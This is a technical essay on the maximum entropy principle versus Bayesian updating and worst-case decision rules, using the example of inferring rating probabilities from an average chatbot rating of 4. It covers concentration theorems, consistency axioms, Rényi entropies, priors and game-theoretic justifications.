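For N raters, the number of sequences with given frequencies grows roughly as exp(N × entropy), with entropy in natural units, so a small difference in entropy makes a very large difference in the number of sequences when N is large. The frequencies in the last row have an entropy of 1.92 bits, just below the maximum of 1.94. With 1,000 raters, the sequences that match the maximum-entropy frequencies as closely as possible outnumber those with the last row's frequencies by roughly half a million to one. By the concentration theorem, as N grows, almost all the sequences with a given average have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy distribution.

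The original theorem doesn't specify how large N must be. Oikonomou and Grünwald give explicit numbers and allow the average to be slightly off, since a finite number of tosses often can't match it exactly. For the die with the 10% cap, about 437,000 tosses are enough to guarantee that, in all but one in a million of the permitted sequences, the differences from the maximum-entropy frequencies add up to at most 0.02 over the six faces. The guarantee is cautious; in a two-outcome case that they could count exactly, their formula required 4,699 trials when 1,350 were enough.

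The theorem justifies treating the maximum-entropy values as probabilities only if every sequence is equally likely. In the notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), the statistician Shalizi concludes that the method works as a "short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances". In those circumstances, we draw large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only the ones with the right average. If the ratings come from some other distribution, the samples we keep concentrate around the tilt of that distribution. For raters whose ratings are distributed like the invented past ratings in the previous section, the chance of a 1 would be 0.116 instead of 0.048.

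Equal counting also fits the data poorly. If all sequences of ratings are equally likely, each rater in effect picks one of the five ratings at random, and the expected rating is 3. The average of 1,000 such ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so an average of 4 would be 22 standard deviations too high. The theorem requires a large sample, but a large sample that averages 4 is overwhelming evidence that the sequences were not equally likely. A defender can reply that the argument is only a count of possibilities and involves no claim about how raters behave. Oikonomou and Grünwald stress that their own setting contains no randomness. But turning a count of possibilities into a probability requires the principle of indifference, this time applied to sequences.

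If a three-sided die has an average score of 2, maximum entropy gives each side a probability of 1/3. Neapolitan and Jiang objected in 2014 that the probability of a 2 could be as high as 1, while those of a 1 and a 3 can't exceed 1/2. They treated all compatible distributions as equally likely and averaged them, which gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Miller and Soleimani (2015) reply that with 1,000 tosses, equal frequencies can arise in more than 10²⁴ times as many ways as the rival frequencies. They call the assumption of equally likely distributions strong and unjustified, but acknowledge that their own argument assumes equally likely sequences of tosses. They also point out that maximum entropy gives the rival answer if we add the expected square of the score, 4.5, as a second constraint. This proves little, because the two constraints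 leave only one possible distribution for a three-sided die, so any method would return it.

For ratings with an average of 4, the disagreement matters less. The average of all compatible distributions is the average of the tetrahedron's four corners, which gives ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.063, 0.083, 0.125, 0.250 and 0.479. The probability of a 1 is about a third higher than under maximum entropy, and the other probabilities are close.

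### The argument from consistency

Shore and Johnson took a different route in 1980. They asked which rules for choosing a distribution give the same answer when there are several ways to use the same information, and concluded that only minimising relative entropy does. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list the axioms as follows:

- Uniqueness: the rule gives one answer.
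- Permutation invariance: relabelling the outcomes, along with their scores, makes no difference. The version for continuous scores requires the same answer after a change of coordinates.
- Subset independence: if we have separate information about low ratings and about high ratings, we can treat each group on its own or both together.
- System independence: if we have separate information about two unrelated systems, such as the ratings of two responses, we can treat each on its own or both together.

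Later versions often add a fifth axiom, that with no information the answer is the uniform distribution.

Uffink, in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), argues that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. The problem is Shore and Johnson's system independence requirement, which says that the joint distribution of two systems must be the product of their separate distributions when we have no information linking them. As Jizba and Korbel put it, having no information about an interaction is different from knowing that there is none. For example, if the same raters score two responses, a strict rater may mark both down, even though we have no information about this.

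Without the product requirement, the axioms permit a family of rules. Each rule maximises (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a)) for some positive number a, called the order. The logarithm of this quantity is the Rényi entropy, which approaches Shannon entropy as the order approaches 1. The choice of order changes the probabilities even for a single response. With a mean of 4, order 2 gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of exactly 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Order 1/2 gives a rating of 1 a probability of 0.061, and Shannon entropy gives it 0.048. An analyst who cites the axioms to support 0.048 is therefore relying on the product requirement, even though the problem involves only one response.

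Choosing an order other than 1 also has a weakness, since it introduces a correlation whose direction nobody has evidence for. Suppose a model passes each of two tests with probability 0.6, and we know nothing about how the results are related. Shannon entropy (order 1) treats the results as independent, so the probability that the model passes both is 0.36. Order 2 gives 0.35, a slight negative correlation, and order 1/2 gives about 0.365, a slight positive one. Independence is still an assumption, but it is more neutral than a correlation in either direction.

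In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) try to restore uniqueness without assuming the product form. They consider only systems already known to be independent, and show that separate and joint inferences then agree only if both systems have the same order. Since any system could be paired with a distant, unrelated one, they conclude that all systems must have the same order. They argue that the success of thermodynamics shows this order is 1. The argument is persuasive if a universal rule exists, but that is disputed, and evidence from gases near equilibrium may not apply to opinions about chatbots.

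Dimitrov, in *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information*, identifies the gap in Shore and Johnson's proof and closes it by adding a requirement. If two researchers learn the averages of two different variables in opposite orders, both should reach the same distribution as someone who learns both averages at once. This again singles out relative entropy, but Dimitrov concedes that the requirement generally fails when both averages concern the same variable. Suppose we first tilt the ratings to a mean of 4 and later learn that 10% of them are 1s. Updating on the new fact alone lowers the mean to 3.84, which contradicts what we learned first. We can avoid this by keeping a list of everything we know and imposing it all at once.

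### When to use another entropy

Recent work on generalised entropies treats independence as a condition to check. Jizba and Korbel give a quantum example in which we know only the average of one measurement on a pair of particles. For some values of that average, maximising Shannon entropy implies that the particles are entangled, although an unentangled state fits the data equally well. Maximising Rényi entropy of order 2 or above avoids this error. The wider case for using these entropies is still contested, and *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) argues that they add structure that isn't in the evidence.

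Ferro and colleagues propose a practical test based on how the number of possible configurations grows with the size of the system. If it grows exponentially, Shannon entropy is appropriate. Ordinary ratings pass because each new rater who is free to choose any of five ratings multiplies the number of possible sequences by five. They would fail if raters copied one another so closely that additional raters added few new possibilities.

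When the test fails, Ferro and colleagues estimate the order from data. They estimated an order of about 1.82 from 1,000 observations of a simulated chain of 100 binary variables that changes value only four times. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) adds an axiom that a uniform distribution should give no information about the order, and finds that only Rényi entropy satisfies it. Both approaches require more than an average score. Every order can match a mean of 4, so an evaluator cannot estimate the right order without the individual ratings.

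## Updating on an observed average by Bayes' rule

Maximum entropy treats an average of 4 as an expected value and ignores how many people gave ratings. If the 4 is the mean of actual ratings, an analyst can instead treat it as data and update a prior by Bayes' rule, and the result then depends on the number of raters. With a simple prior, the chance that the next rater gives a 1 is 0.125 after three ratings that average 4, 0.084 after twenty, and 0.063 after a very large number. With equal starting weights, maximum entropy gives 0.048 in all three cases.

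### The procedure

The unknown quantities are the long-run frequencies p₁ to p₅ with which raters of this kind give each rating. The analyst takes four steps:

1. Choose a prior g(p) over all possible sets of frequencies.
2. Work out P(m | p), the probability of the reported average m under each set of frequencies.
3. Multiply the two and rescale the result to get the posterior.
4. Average pₖ over the posterior to get the probability that the next rating is k.

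In one formula, this is

P(next = k | m) = ∫ pₖ P(m | p) g(p) dp / ∫ P(m | p) g(p) dp.

The procedure suits an analyst whose prior is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the ratings doesn't affect their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who takes this view of an unlimited series of ratings must reason as if the ratings had unknown long-run frequencies with a prior over them, though his theorem doesn't determine that prior.

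A common choice is the Dirichlet prior. Its density is proportional to p₁^(a₁−1) × … × p₅^(a₅−1), where each rating has its own positive parameter aₖ. If the analyst sees the individual ratings, and nₖ of the N ratings are k, the chance that the next one is k is

(nₖ + aₖ) / (N + a₁ + … + a₅).

The parameters therefore act like earlier ratings added to the new ones. When they all equal 1, the prior is flat, meaning that every set of frequencies has the same density. An analyst who knows only the average applies this formula to every set of counts consistent with that average, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of its set of counts.

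### From three raters to very many

A flat prior makes every set of counts equally probable, so in small cases the posterior can be found by counting. Three raters can produce 35 sets of counts, and three of these average 4: three 4s; a 3, a 4 and a 5; or a 2 and two 5s. Each of the three therefore has a posterior probability of 1/3. The expected number of 4s is 4/3, and the chance that a fourth rater gives a 4 is (4/3 + 1)/8, or about 0.292.

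The table also includes the case where the analyst already knows that each rating has a long-run frequency of 0.2. All sequences of ratings are then equally probable, instead of all sets of counts.

| Assumption and prediction, for three ratings that average 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, one of the three ratings | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| Flat prior, the fourth rating | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
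| Known equal frequencies, one of the three | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| Known equal frequencies, the fourth rating | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.048 | 0.084 | 0.148 | 0.261 | 0.459 |

Predicting a rating that contributed to the average is different from predicting a new one. None of the three ratings can be a 1, so a probability of 0.048 for a 1 is wrong for them. For a fourth rater, 0.048 is possible but surprisingly low after so little evidence. In *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle*, Porta Mana (2009) makes this comparison for fifteen dice problems, with averages of 3.5, 5 and 6 from samples of various sizes. He finds the maximum-entropy answers for new throws unreasonable even after twelve throws. If all twelve are 6s, maximum entropy makes another 6 certain, while a flat prior gives it a probability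 of 0.72.

With twenty raters, 108 of the 10,626 possible sets of counts average 4, and the chance of a 1 from the next rater falls to 0.084. As the number of raters grows, the sets of counts fill the tetrahedron of compatible distributions evenly, so the probabilities approach those of Neapolitan and Jiang's rule, such as 0.063 for a 1 and 0.125 for a 3. Assuming a flat prior and a very large sample is therefore one way to justify that rule.

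The expected next rating under a flat prior is (4N + 15)/(N + 5), because the prior acts like five earlier ratings that add up to 15. This gives 3.375 after three ratings, 3.8 after twenty and 3.995 after a thousand. The sample size can change a decision. In the example where a 1 means $1,000 of harm, the expected harm from a rating of 1 is $125 after three ratings but $84 after twenty, so a $100 safeguard is worthwhile only after three.

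The analyst's beliefs about how much raters agree depend heavily on whether every set of counts or every sequence of ratings is treated as equally likely. A flat prior over the frequencies of the five scores gives "all twenty ratings are 4s" the same probability as "one 1, two 2s, two 3s, six 4s and nine 5s". If the scores are known to be equally frequent, the second is about 2.3 billion times as probable, but then we can't learn anything about the next rater from the average, because that requires some uncertainty about the frequencies.

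Bayesian updating with a flat prior shares a weakness with maximum entropy: the result depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the form has two top options that both count as a 5, a flat prior over the six options raises the limiting chance of a 1 from 0.063 to 0.070.

### An average at the midpoint

The two methods differ more clearly when a very large sample averages 3. Maximum entropy gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2, while Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives them 0.167, 0.208, 0.250, 0.208 and 0.167, in order.

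If the mean rating is 3, all the ratings can be 3s, but at most two thirds can be 2s and at most half can be 1s. Averaging evenly over the compatible distributions therefore gives 3 the highest probability. Before learning this, the same analyst would give each rating a probability of 0.2, so learning that the average is 3 changes the probabilities even though 3 was already the expected value.

*The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) analyzes the die from Jaynes's Brandeis lectures and explains this effect for a die that averages 3.5. Someone who knows nothing about the die must allow for expected rolls anywhere from 1 to 6, but someone who knows the expected roll is 3.5 can exclude nearly all the possible distributions. With a flat prior, knowing the expected roll raises the probabilities of a 3 and a 4 to 0.193 each and lowers those of a 1 and a 6 to 0.141 each.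 Maximum entropy gives both people the same uniform distribution.

### Error bars on the probabilities

A posterior over frequencies also shows how uncertain each frequency is. Van Enk compares Jaynes's solution for a die that averages 4.5 with two alternatives that assign probabilities to the die's unknown chances. One maximises entropy over these possible chances and requires only that the expected roll be 4.5. The other starts from a flat prior and conditions on an average of 4.5 over very many tosses.

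| Solution for a die that averages 4.5 | Chance of a 1 | Error bar | Chance of a 6 | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaynes's maximum entropy over faces | 0.054 | none | 0.347 | none |
| Maximum entropy over unknown chances | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.380 | 0.214 |
| Bayesian updating from a flat prior | 0.062 | 0.050 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

The error bars are standard deviations of the unknown chances, and several are nearly as large as the probabilities. Van Enk concludes that it is somewhat futile to argue over which probability for a 6 is most reasonable. That goes too far for a single bet, because he also says that the odds on one toss depend only on the probability, not its error bar. Someone who bets on a 6 should therefore still care whether its probability is 0.347 or 0.380.

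The error bar matters when predicting more than one toss. The probability that two tosses both land on a given face is the square of that face's probability plus the square of its error bar. For ratings with an average of 4 and a flat prior, the chance of a 1 is 0.0625 with an error bar of 0.048, so the chance that the next two raters both give a 1 is about 0.0063, compared with 0.0039 from squaring 0.0625 alone. If the next rater does give a 1, the chance that the following rater also gives a 1 rises to 0.10. Jaynes acknowledged that his solution covers only a single toss and can't supply joint probabilities like these.

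The posterior also helps in deciding whether to buy the $100 safeguard, which is worth its price if p₁ is above 0.1. The expected p₁ is only 0.0625, but there is about a 22% chance that p₁ is above 0.1, which may be reason enough to ask for the individual ratings.

### When the frequencies are already known

Bayes' rule sometimes leads to an exponential tilt. Suppose N scores are independent draws from known weights q, and we learn that their average is m. As N grows, the distribution of a score picked at random from the sample approaches the exponential tilt of q with mean m. This result is called the conditional limit theorem. *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (Van Campenhout and Cover, 1981) proposes it as a physical reason why maximum-entropy distributions appear. If the weights are equal, the limit is the ordinary maximum-entropy distribution.

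We can see why from a sample in which all five ratings are equally likely beforehand and the observed average is 4. If the first rating is a 5 instead of a 4, the other ratings need to add up to one point less. This lower total is more probable because it is closer to what we would expect from ratings that average 3 beforehand. In large samples, a first rating of 5 is therefore about 1.76 times as probable as a 4, and this ratio approaches the one that maximum entropy gives.

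As *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) recounts, Csiszár extended the theorem in 1984 to general convex constraints, which need not specify a mean. The same work bounds how quickly the number of draws predicted together can grow with the sample. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives a version in which we know only that the observed frequencies lie in some suitable convex set. The distribution of one draw then converges to the member of that set with the lowest relative entropy to q. For five equally likely ratings, learning that the average was at least 4 therefore leads to the same limit as learning that it was exactly 4, since higher averages are much less likely.

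The draws are independent, so the next draw keeps the original weights and the theorem doesn't apply to it. In Porta Mana's example of a fair die that averages 5, the chance of a 6 on the next throw is still 1/6, but the chance that a given throw in the sample was a 6 is 0.450 for six throws and 0.464 for twelve, and it approaches the maximum-entropy value of 0.478 as the number of throws grows.

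The same distinction applies to the invented past ratings, in which 20% are 1s and the mean is 3.6. If we are sure of those frequencies, an average of 4 from twenty raters is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, which could easily happen by chance. The chance that a randomly chosen member of this group gave a 1 is close to the tilted value of 0.116. The next rater still has a 0.20 chance of giving a 1, because a high average in one sample doesn't change the frequencies we were sure of.

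### From a sample mean to an expected value

What Uffink calls a "constraint rule" usually requires the expected value to equal the observed sample mean. Under this rule, the maximum-entropy prediction for a new rating does not depend on the sample size.

Jaynes tried to justify the rule by fitting a tilted distribution to the data. If we choose the λ that makes the observed ratings most probable, the fitted mean equals the sample mean exactly. Caticha objects that this leaves out the prior for λ. With the prior included, the most probable λ satisfies

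expected score = sample mean + (1/N) × d log g(λ)/dλ,

where g(λ) is the prior density. Suppose that the prior for λ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the last term is −λ/N. After three ratings of 5, the best-fitting λ is about 1.22 instead of infinity. The expected next rating is 4.59, and the chance of another 5 is 0.71 instead of 1. A flat prior over the frequencies themselves gives 0.5. Either answer is more sensible than certainty, but the gap between them shows how much the prior matters in such a small sample.

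Caticha's objection also applies to large samples. Someone with the individual ratings could compute the average of their squares or cubes as easily as the average of the ratings. Without a reason to think the mean is the relevant quantity, the data don't favour using one of these averages as a constraint over another. He concludes that maximum entropy isn't designed for problems where data are the only information.

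### The conflict with probability theory

Friedman and Shimony (1971), in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory*, found a conflict that doesn't depend on small samples. Suppose that an analyst has a list of five ratings today and will learn their expected value tomorrow. Today, maximum entropy gives each rating a probability of 0.2. By the laws of probability, today's probability of a 3 must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely the analyst thinks each one is. But tomorrow's maximum-entropy probability of a 3 will be

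1 / (e^(−2λ) + e^(−λ) + 1 + e^λ + e^(2λ)).

The denominator is 5 when λ = 0 and larger for any other λ, so the probability is 0.2 if the expected value is 3 and lower otherwise. The average of these probabilities can equal 0.2 only if the analyst is already certain that the expected value will be 3. The same argument applies to any scale with three or more different scores. It does not apply to a pass-or-fail test, where the average score alone determines both probabilities.

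This inconsistency can cost the analyst money. Say they pay $20 today for a ticket that pays $100 if the next rating is a 3. Tomorrow they will value the ticket at $14.80 if they hear that the expected rating is 2 or 4, and never at more than $20. If they then sell it at its new value, they lose money unless the expected rating is exactly 3. An analyst who starts from a flat prior and conditions on an average from a very large sample avoids this problem. Their probability of a 3 rises to 0.25 for an average of 3 and falls to 0.125 for an average of 4, and these changes cancel out across all possible averages.

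In *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986), Teddy Seidenfeld examined how far maximum entropy and conditioning agree. His Result 1 is that they match when the starting distribution is uniform and the new information only makes some events certain or impossible. For example, if we learn that a rating is not a 1, both methods give each of the other four ratings a probability of 0.25. His Result 2 is the dependence on the list of outcomes that we saw with the fourteen-outcome die.

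Result 3 builds on Friedman and Shimony's theorem. No exchangeable prior can reproduce the maximum-entropy predictions if we follow Jaynes in setting the expected next value equal to the observed average. For example, after a single rating of 4, maximum entropy gives a 0.459 chance that the next rating is a 5. After a single 5, it makes another 5 certain. If each rating had a probability of 0.2 at the start, the sequence 4, 5 would have a probability of about 0.092 and the sequence 5, 4 a probability of zero, but an exchangeable prior must give both orders the same probability.

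Seidenfeld also describes a conflict that arises when we learn something about a single roll. A die has an expected roll of 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that the roll is odd, conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, with a mean of 3. If we instead keep the expected value at 3.5 and maximise entropy over the odd faces, we get probabilities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. The second answer makes a 5 more than twice as likely as a 1, although learning that the roll is odd gives us no reason to prefer either. A defender of maximum entropy can reply that 3.5 was our expectation before we knew the roll was odd, and that we shouldn't impose it afterwards. By that reasoning, analysts must check that an old average still describes their current expectation before they use it.

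### Replies from defenders of maximum entropy

Caticha replies that Friedman and Shimony confuse two kinds of ignorance. We might know that the mean of a die is the relevant quantity without knowing its value. Averaging over the possible means is then correct, and so is the result that the middle face of a three-sided die is less likely than the others. But if we know nothing about the die, we have no reason to single out the mean. We could relabel the faces 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 3 and 1 and average over the possible means of the new labels, which would make a different face the least likely. In that case, he says, we should ignore the unknown mean and keep the uniform distribution.

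This resolves the paradox for someone who will never learn the mean. It is less convincing for the analyst with the ticket, who knows today that tomorrow's information will be a mean. Caticha allows an analyst to use a mean just because its value is known, even if it may not be relevant. The analyst can therefore start from 0.2, follow Caticha's advice on both days and still lose money.

Jon Williamson's *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) rejects conditioning as a universal rule. He holds that at each point we should use maximum entropy to choose the least committal probabilities that fit all our current evidence, instead of carrying old conditional probabilities forward. The two approaches agree when the new evidence is an event that had a prior probability, its only effect is to make that event certain, and conditioning on it doesn't violate any other constraint.

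His view is most plausible when an analyst learns something that the prior never covered. For example, if someone announces that the expected rating in a simulation is 4, an analyst who assigned probabilities only to individual ratings has nothing to condition on. But any prior over sequences of ratings already gives a sample average a probability. An analyst who refuses to condition on that average gives up information about the sample size, and needs a reason to do so.

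### Priors that reproduce maximum entropy

Some exchangeable priors give results close to the maximum-entropy distribution when the sample is large. *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus* (Porta Mana, 2017) uses one whose density, for five equally weighted ratings with frequencies p₁ to p₅, is proportional to L!/((Lp₁)! × … × (Lp₅)!). When L is large, this grows roughly as exp(L × entropy), so the prior gives much more weight to high-entropy frequencies. A large sample of N ratings restricts the posterior to distributions whose mean is close to the observed average, and the prior then concentrates the posterior near the one with the highest entropy. This requires N, L and N/L to be large, and N to be much larger than the number of possible outcomes.

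The dice tables show that the prior gives cautious answers for small samples and nearly the maximum-entropy answer for large ones. With L = 50 and an average of 5, the chance that the next throw is a 6 is 0.224 after twelve throws and 0.480 after a very large number, compared with 0.478 under maximum entropy.

This doesn't contradict Friedman and Shimony, because the prior puts nearly all its probability on long-run means near the middle of the scale. For ratings from 1 to 5 and L = 50, the prior standard deviation of the long-run mean is only about 0.2, so a mean of 4 is about five standard deviations from 3. As L grows, the approximation to maximum entropy improves, but the prior also concentrates more tightly around a mean of 3. An analyst who considers a mean of 4 plausible before seeing the data has a different prior and should expect a different answer.

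Strong confidence in equal frequencies is also not enough to produce maximum entropy. A Dirichlet prior with large, equal parameters concentrates around 0.2 for every rating too. If the sample is much larger still and averages 4, it gives probabilities of 0.071, 0.090, 0.124, 0.200 and 0.515, which are further from the maximum-entropy values than the flat prior's are. In effect, this prior minimises relative entropy with the two distributions swapped, which is the sum of q log(q/p), where q is uniform.

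One can also assume from the start that only the average of past ratings matters for predicting new ones. The possible distributions are then all tilts, and a large sample with an average of 4 selects the tilt with that mean. Porta Mana rejects this model because it makes any other information about the same sample irrelevant to new ratings. If the evaluator later revealed that a quarter of the raters gave a 1 and the rest gave a 5, the prediction for the next rater would not change.

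Porta Mana concludes that maximum entropy is an approximation to Bayesian updating under a particular prior and "not a principle at all", but he leaves the choice of that prior open. He has not found an intuitive assumption that leads to it, whereas a Dirichlet prior with equal parameters follows if the chance of a rating depends only on how often that rating occurred and on the sample size. The case for using maximum entropy to predict new ratings therefore depends on reasons to favour high-entropy frequencies before seeing the average.

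### Choosing a method for a given average

The right method depends on where the average came from and which rating the analyst wants to predict. The table uses equal starting weights for the stated expectation, a flat prior for unknown frequencies, and the invented past ratings for known frequencies.

| Where the 4 came from | Rating to predict | Method | Chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expectation fixed by the designer of a simulation | Any simulated rating | Maximum entropy | 0.048 |
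| Twenty ratings with unknown frequencies | One of the twenty | Bayesian updating | 0.055 |
| Twenty ratings with unknown frequencies | The next one | Bayesian updating | 0.084 |
| A very large sample with unknown frequencies | The next one | Bayesian updating | 0.063 |
| A large sample from known frequencies | One of the sample | Exponential tilt | 0.116 |
| A large sample from known frequencies | The next one | Keep the known frequencies | 0.20 |

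For very large samples with unknown frequencies, the analyst can compare the flat prior's 0.063 with maximum entropy's 0.048. If these values lead to different decisions, adding more raters won't resolve the difference, because both values are already based on an unlimited sample. Knowing the individual ratings, or even just their variance, would help more. If a large sample supposedly comes from known frequencies but its average is far from their mean, the analyst should reconsider whether those frequencies still apply.

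These calculations also assume that the next rating is exchangeable with the ones behind the average. That is reasonable if another rater from the same pool scores the same response, but not if the average covers easy and hard questions and the next question is known to be hard. In that case the analyst needs a model of how scores vary with difficulty, since even an unlimited sample of mixed questions would give the wrong score frequencies for hard ones.

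## Deciding without settling on one distribution

An analyst who can't justify picking one compatible distribution can keep them all and work out what they imply for the decision. Suppose releasing a response gains 1 unit, a rating of 1 subtracts 10, and withholding the response gains nothing. The expected payoff of release is then 1 − 10p₁, where p₁ is the probability of a rating of 1. An average of 4 allows p₁ to be anywhere from 0 to 0.25, so the expected payoff lies between 1 and −1.5. The maximum-entropy distribution puts it at 0.52, but reporting only that figure would hide the possibility that release has a negative expected payoff.

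### Computing the range

For any payoffs u₁ to u₅, the lowest expected payoff is the solution to a linear program, a problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear:

minimise u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + u₃p₃ + u₄p₄ + u₅p₅
subject to p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅ = 1, p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ = 4, and every pₖ ≥ 0.

Maximising instead gives the highest expected payoff. Standard software solves such problems quickly, even with thousands of outcomes, and allows inequality constraints. If the evaluator rounded the average to 4.0, for instance, the true mean may be as low as 3.95, and the lowest expected payoff falls to −1.625.

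When one mean is known, an extreme expected payoff can always be reached with at most two outcomes. Suppose three ratings have positive probability. We can shift probability among them while keeping the total and the mean fixed, because these are only two equations in three unknowns. The expected payoff changes at a constant rate as we shift, so it doesn't rise in at least one of the two directions. If we continue in that direction until one probability reaches zero, we have one rating fewer and an expected payoff that is no higher. The analyst therefore needs to check only the four corners of the tetrahedron. Three of them contain no 1s and give an expected payoff of 1, and the split between 1s and 5s gives −1.5.

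A straight line through the payoff of −9 at a rating of 1 and the payoff of 1 at a rating of 5 confirms the worst case. The line isn't above the payoff at any rating, so the expected payoff can't be below the line's expected value. For every compatible distribution, that value is the line's height at the mean, −1.5.

### Worst cases, averages and more data

Releasing the response is better than withholding it if p₁ is below 0.1. Someone who judges each option by its worst expected payoff withholds, because releasing could have an expected payoff as low as −1.5 and withholding has 0. Someone who averages evenly over the compatible set, as a flat prior does for a very large sample, gets p₁ = 0.0625 and an expected payoff of 0.375, and releases. The worst-case rule withholds when the penalty for a rating of 1 is above 4, averaging when it is above 16, and maximum entropy when it is above about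 21.

Another option is to minimise the maximum regret, where regret is the gap between the expected payoff of a choice and that of the best choice for the true distribution. Withholding has a regret of up to 1, and releasing has a regret of up to 1.5. A team that handles many such responses could release a random 40% of them, which limits the regret to 0.6 per response.

The value of further data also depends on the rule. Under averaging, learning p₁ before deciding would raise the expected payoff from 0.375 to 0.456, so the information is worth about 0.08. Under the regret rule it is worth up to 0.6. Under the worst-case rule it is worth nothing, because p₁ might turn out to be above 0.1, and the team would then withhold the response, as it would have without the data. Giving no value to this information is a serious weakness in a rule meant for people who know little.

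Knowing the variance as well as the average is often enough to decide whether to release. With an average of 4, the variance equals 12p₁ + 6p₂ + 2p₃, so p₁ is at most a twelfth of the variance. If the variance is below 1.2, p₁ is below 0.1 and release has a positive expected payoff under every compatible distribution. Similarly, p₁ is at least (variance − 2)/4, so if the variance is above 2.4, p₁ is above 0.1 and release loses money on average under all of them. For example, if the evaluator also reports a standard deviation of 1.0, the variance is 1.0, and release is justified without choosing a distribution.

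### A worst-case argument for maximum entropy

For one kind of decision, the maximum entropy distribution is also the choice that minimizes the worst-case expected loss. Suppose a forecaster gives each rating k a probability qₖ and receives a penalty of −log qₖ if the next rating is k. This penalty, the log loss, is small if the forecaster thought the rating likely and infinite if they thought it impossible. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution has a mean of 4, and wants the lowest expected loss they can guarantee for every such distribution.

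With equal starting weights, the maximum-entropy forecast p* is exp(λk)/Z. Its loss, log Z − λk, is linear in the rating k, so its expected loss is the same under every distribution with the known average. Since p* is one of these distributions, that expected loss is its entropy, 1.94 bits. If the true distribution is p*, any other forecast q has an expected loss of 1.94 bits plus the relative entropy D(p*‖q), which is positive. Every other forecast therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss.

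Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, showed that maximum entropy can be based on a game of this kind. In the version with codes, an observer chooses a binary code for the outcomes and tries to keep the average message short, whatever compatible distribution nature picks. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives a gambling version, in which a gambler divides their capital among tickets for the outcomes and reinvests the proceeds in every round. If a winning ticket for any of the five ratings pays five times its price, dividing the capital according to the maximum-entropy probabilities makes it grow by about 30% per round in the long run under every compatible distribution, which is more than any other division guarantees.

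Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, proved the result with a similar game but worried that he had rigged the rules, since "any point is the location of the maximum of some function". He answered, crediting Roger Rosenkrantz, that the logarithm is roughly the only payment under which someone who knows the true distribution always does best to report it. With three or more outcomes, this is true if the payment depends only on the probability given to what happened. Other payments that reward honesty also depend on the probabilities given to the other outcomes.

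### Other losses give other distributions

The Brier score is one of those other payments. It adds up the squared differences between each rating's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 for the rating that occurred and 0 for the others. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) show in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that the forecast with the best worst case under the Brier score has probabilities that are linear in the rating, as long as none of them is negative. For ratings with a mean of 4, the probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same values that Rényi entropy of order 2 gave earlier.

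| Forecast for ratings 1 to 5 | Worst expected log loss (bits) | Worst expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy: 0.048, 0.084, 0.148, 0.261, 0.459 | 1.94 | 0.79 |
| Linear: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | infinite | 0.70 |
| Average of the compatible set: 0.063, 0.083, 0.125, 0.250, 0.479 | 2.03 | 0.82 |
| Equal: 0.2 for every rating | 2.32 | 0.80 |

The safest forecast under the Brier score assigns zero probability to a rating of 1. It would have infinite log loss if a rating of 1 occurred, and it would be useless for the release decision.

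The answer changes again when the task is to guess a single rating. Someone who maximises entropy and then guesses the most probable rating will say 5, and will always be wrong if every rating is a 4. Guessing 4 a third of the time and 5 otherwise is better in the worst case, because it is right with probability at least 1/3 under every distribution compatible with the average. Grünwald and Dawid warn that in problems like this, maximising an entropy and then choosing a best response to the resulting distribution isn't always enough to find the right strategy.

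Their general theorem applies to almost any loss. Each decision problem has its own entropy, the lowest expected loss achievable by someone who knew the distribution. Under broad conditions, a worst-case choice is also a best response to the compatible distribution with the highest entropy. In the release decision, every compatible distribution with p₁ of at least 0.1 has the highest entropy, because no choice then has an expected loss below zero, and withholding is a best response to all of them. An analyst who defends the figure of 0.048 by the worst-case argument and then uses it to justify release has therefore switched to a different loss. Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and they point out that its conflict with Bayesian updating also applies to their generalised entropies.

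### Safe and unsafe uses

Grünwald concludes that the maximum-entropy distribution may be wrong and still be useful for some purposes, and he grades those purposes. In the best case, every compatible distribution gives the same answer, so that answer is guaranteed to be correct. This holds for linear payoffs, such as the contractor's $10 per rating point, because the mean alone determines the expected payoff. It also holds for the forecaster's own expected log loss. A forecaster who uses the maximum-entropy distribution and expects to lose 1.94 bits per rating will lose that much on average even if the forecast is badly wrong.

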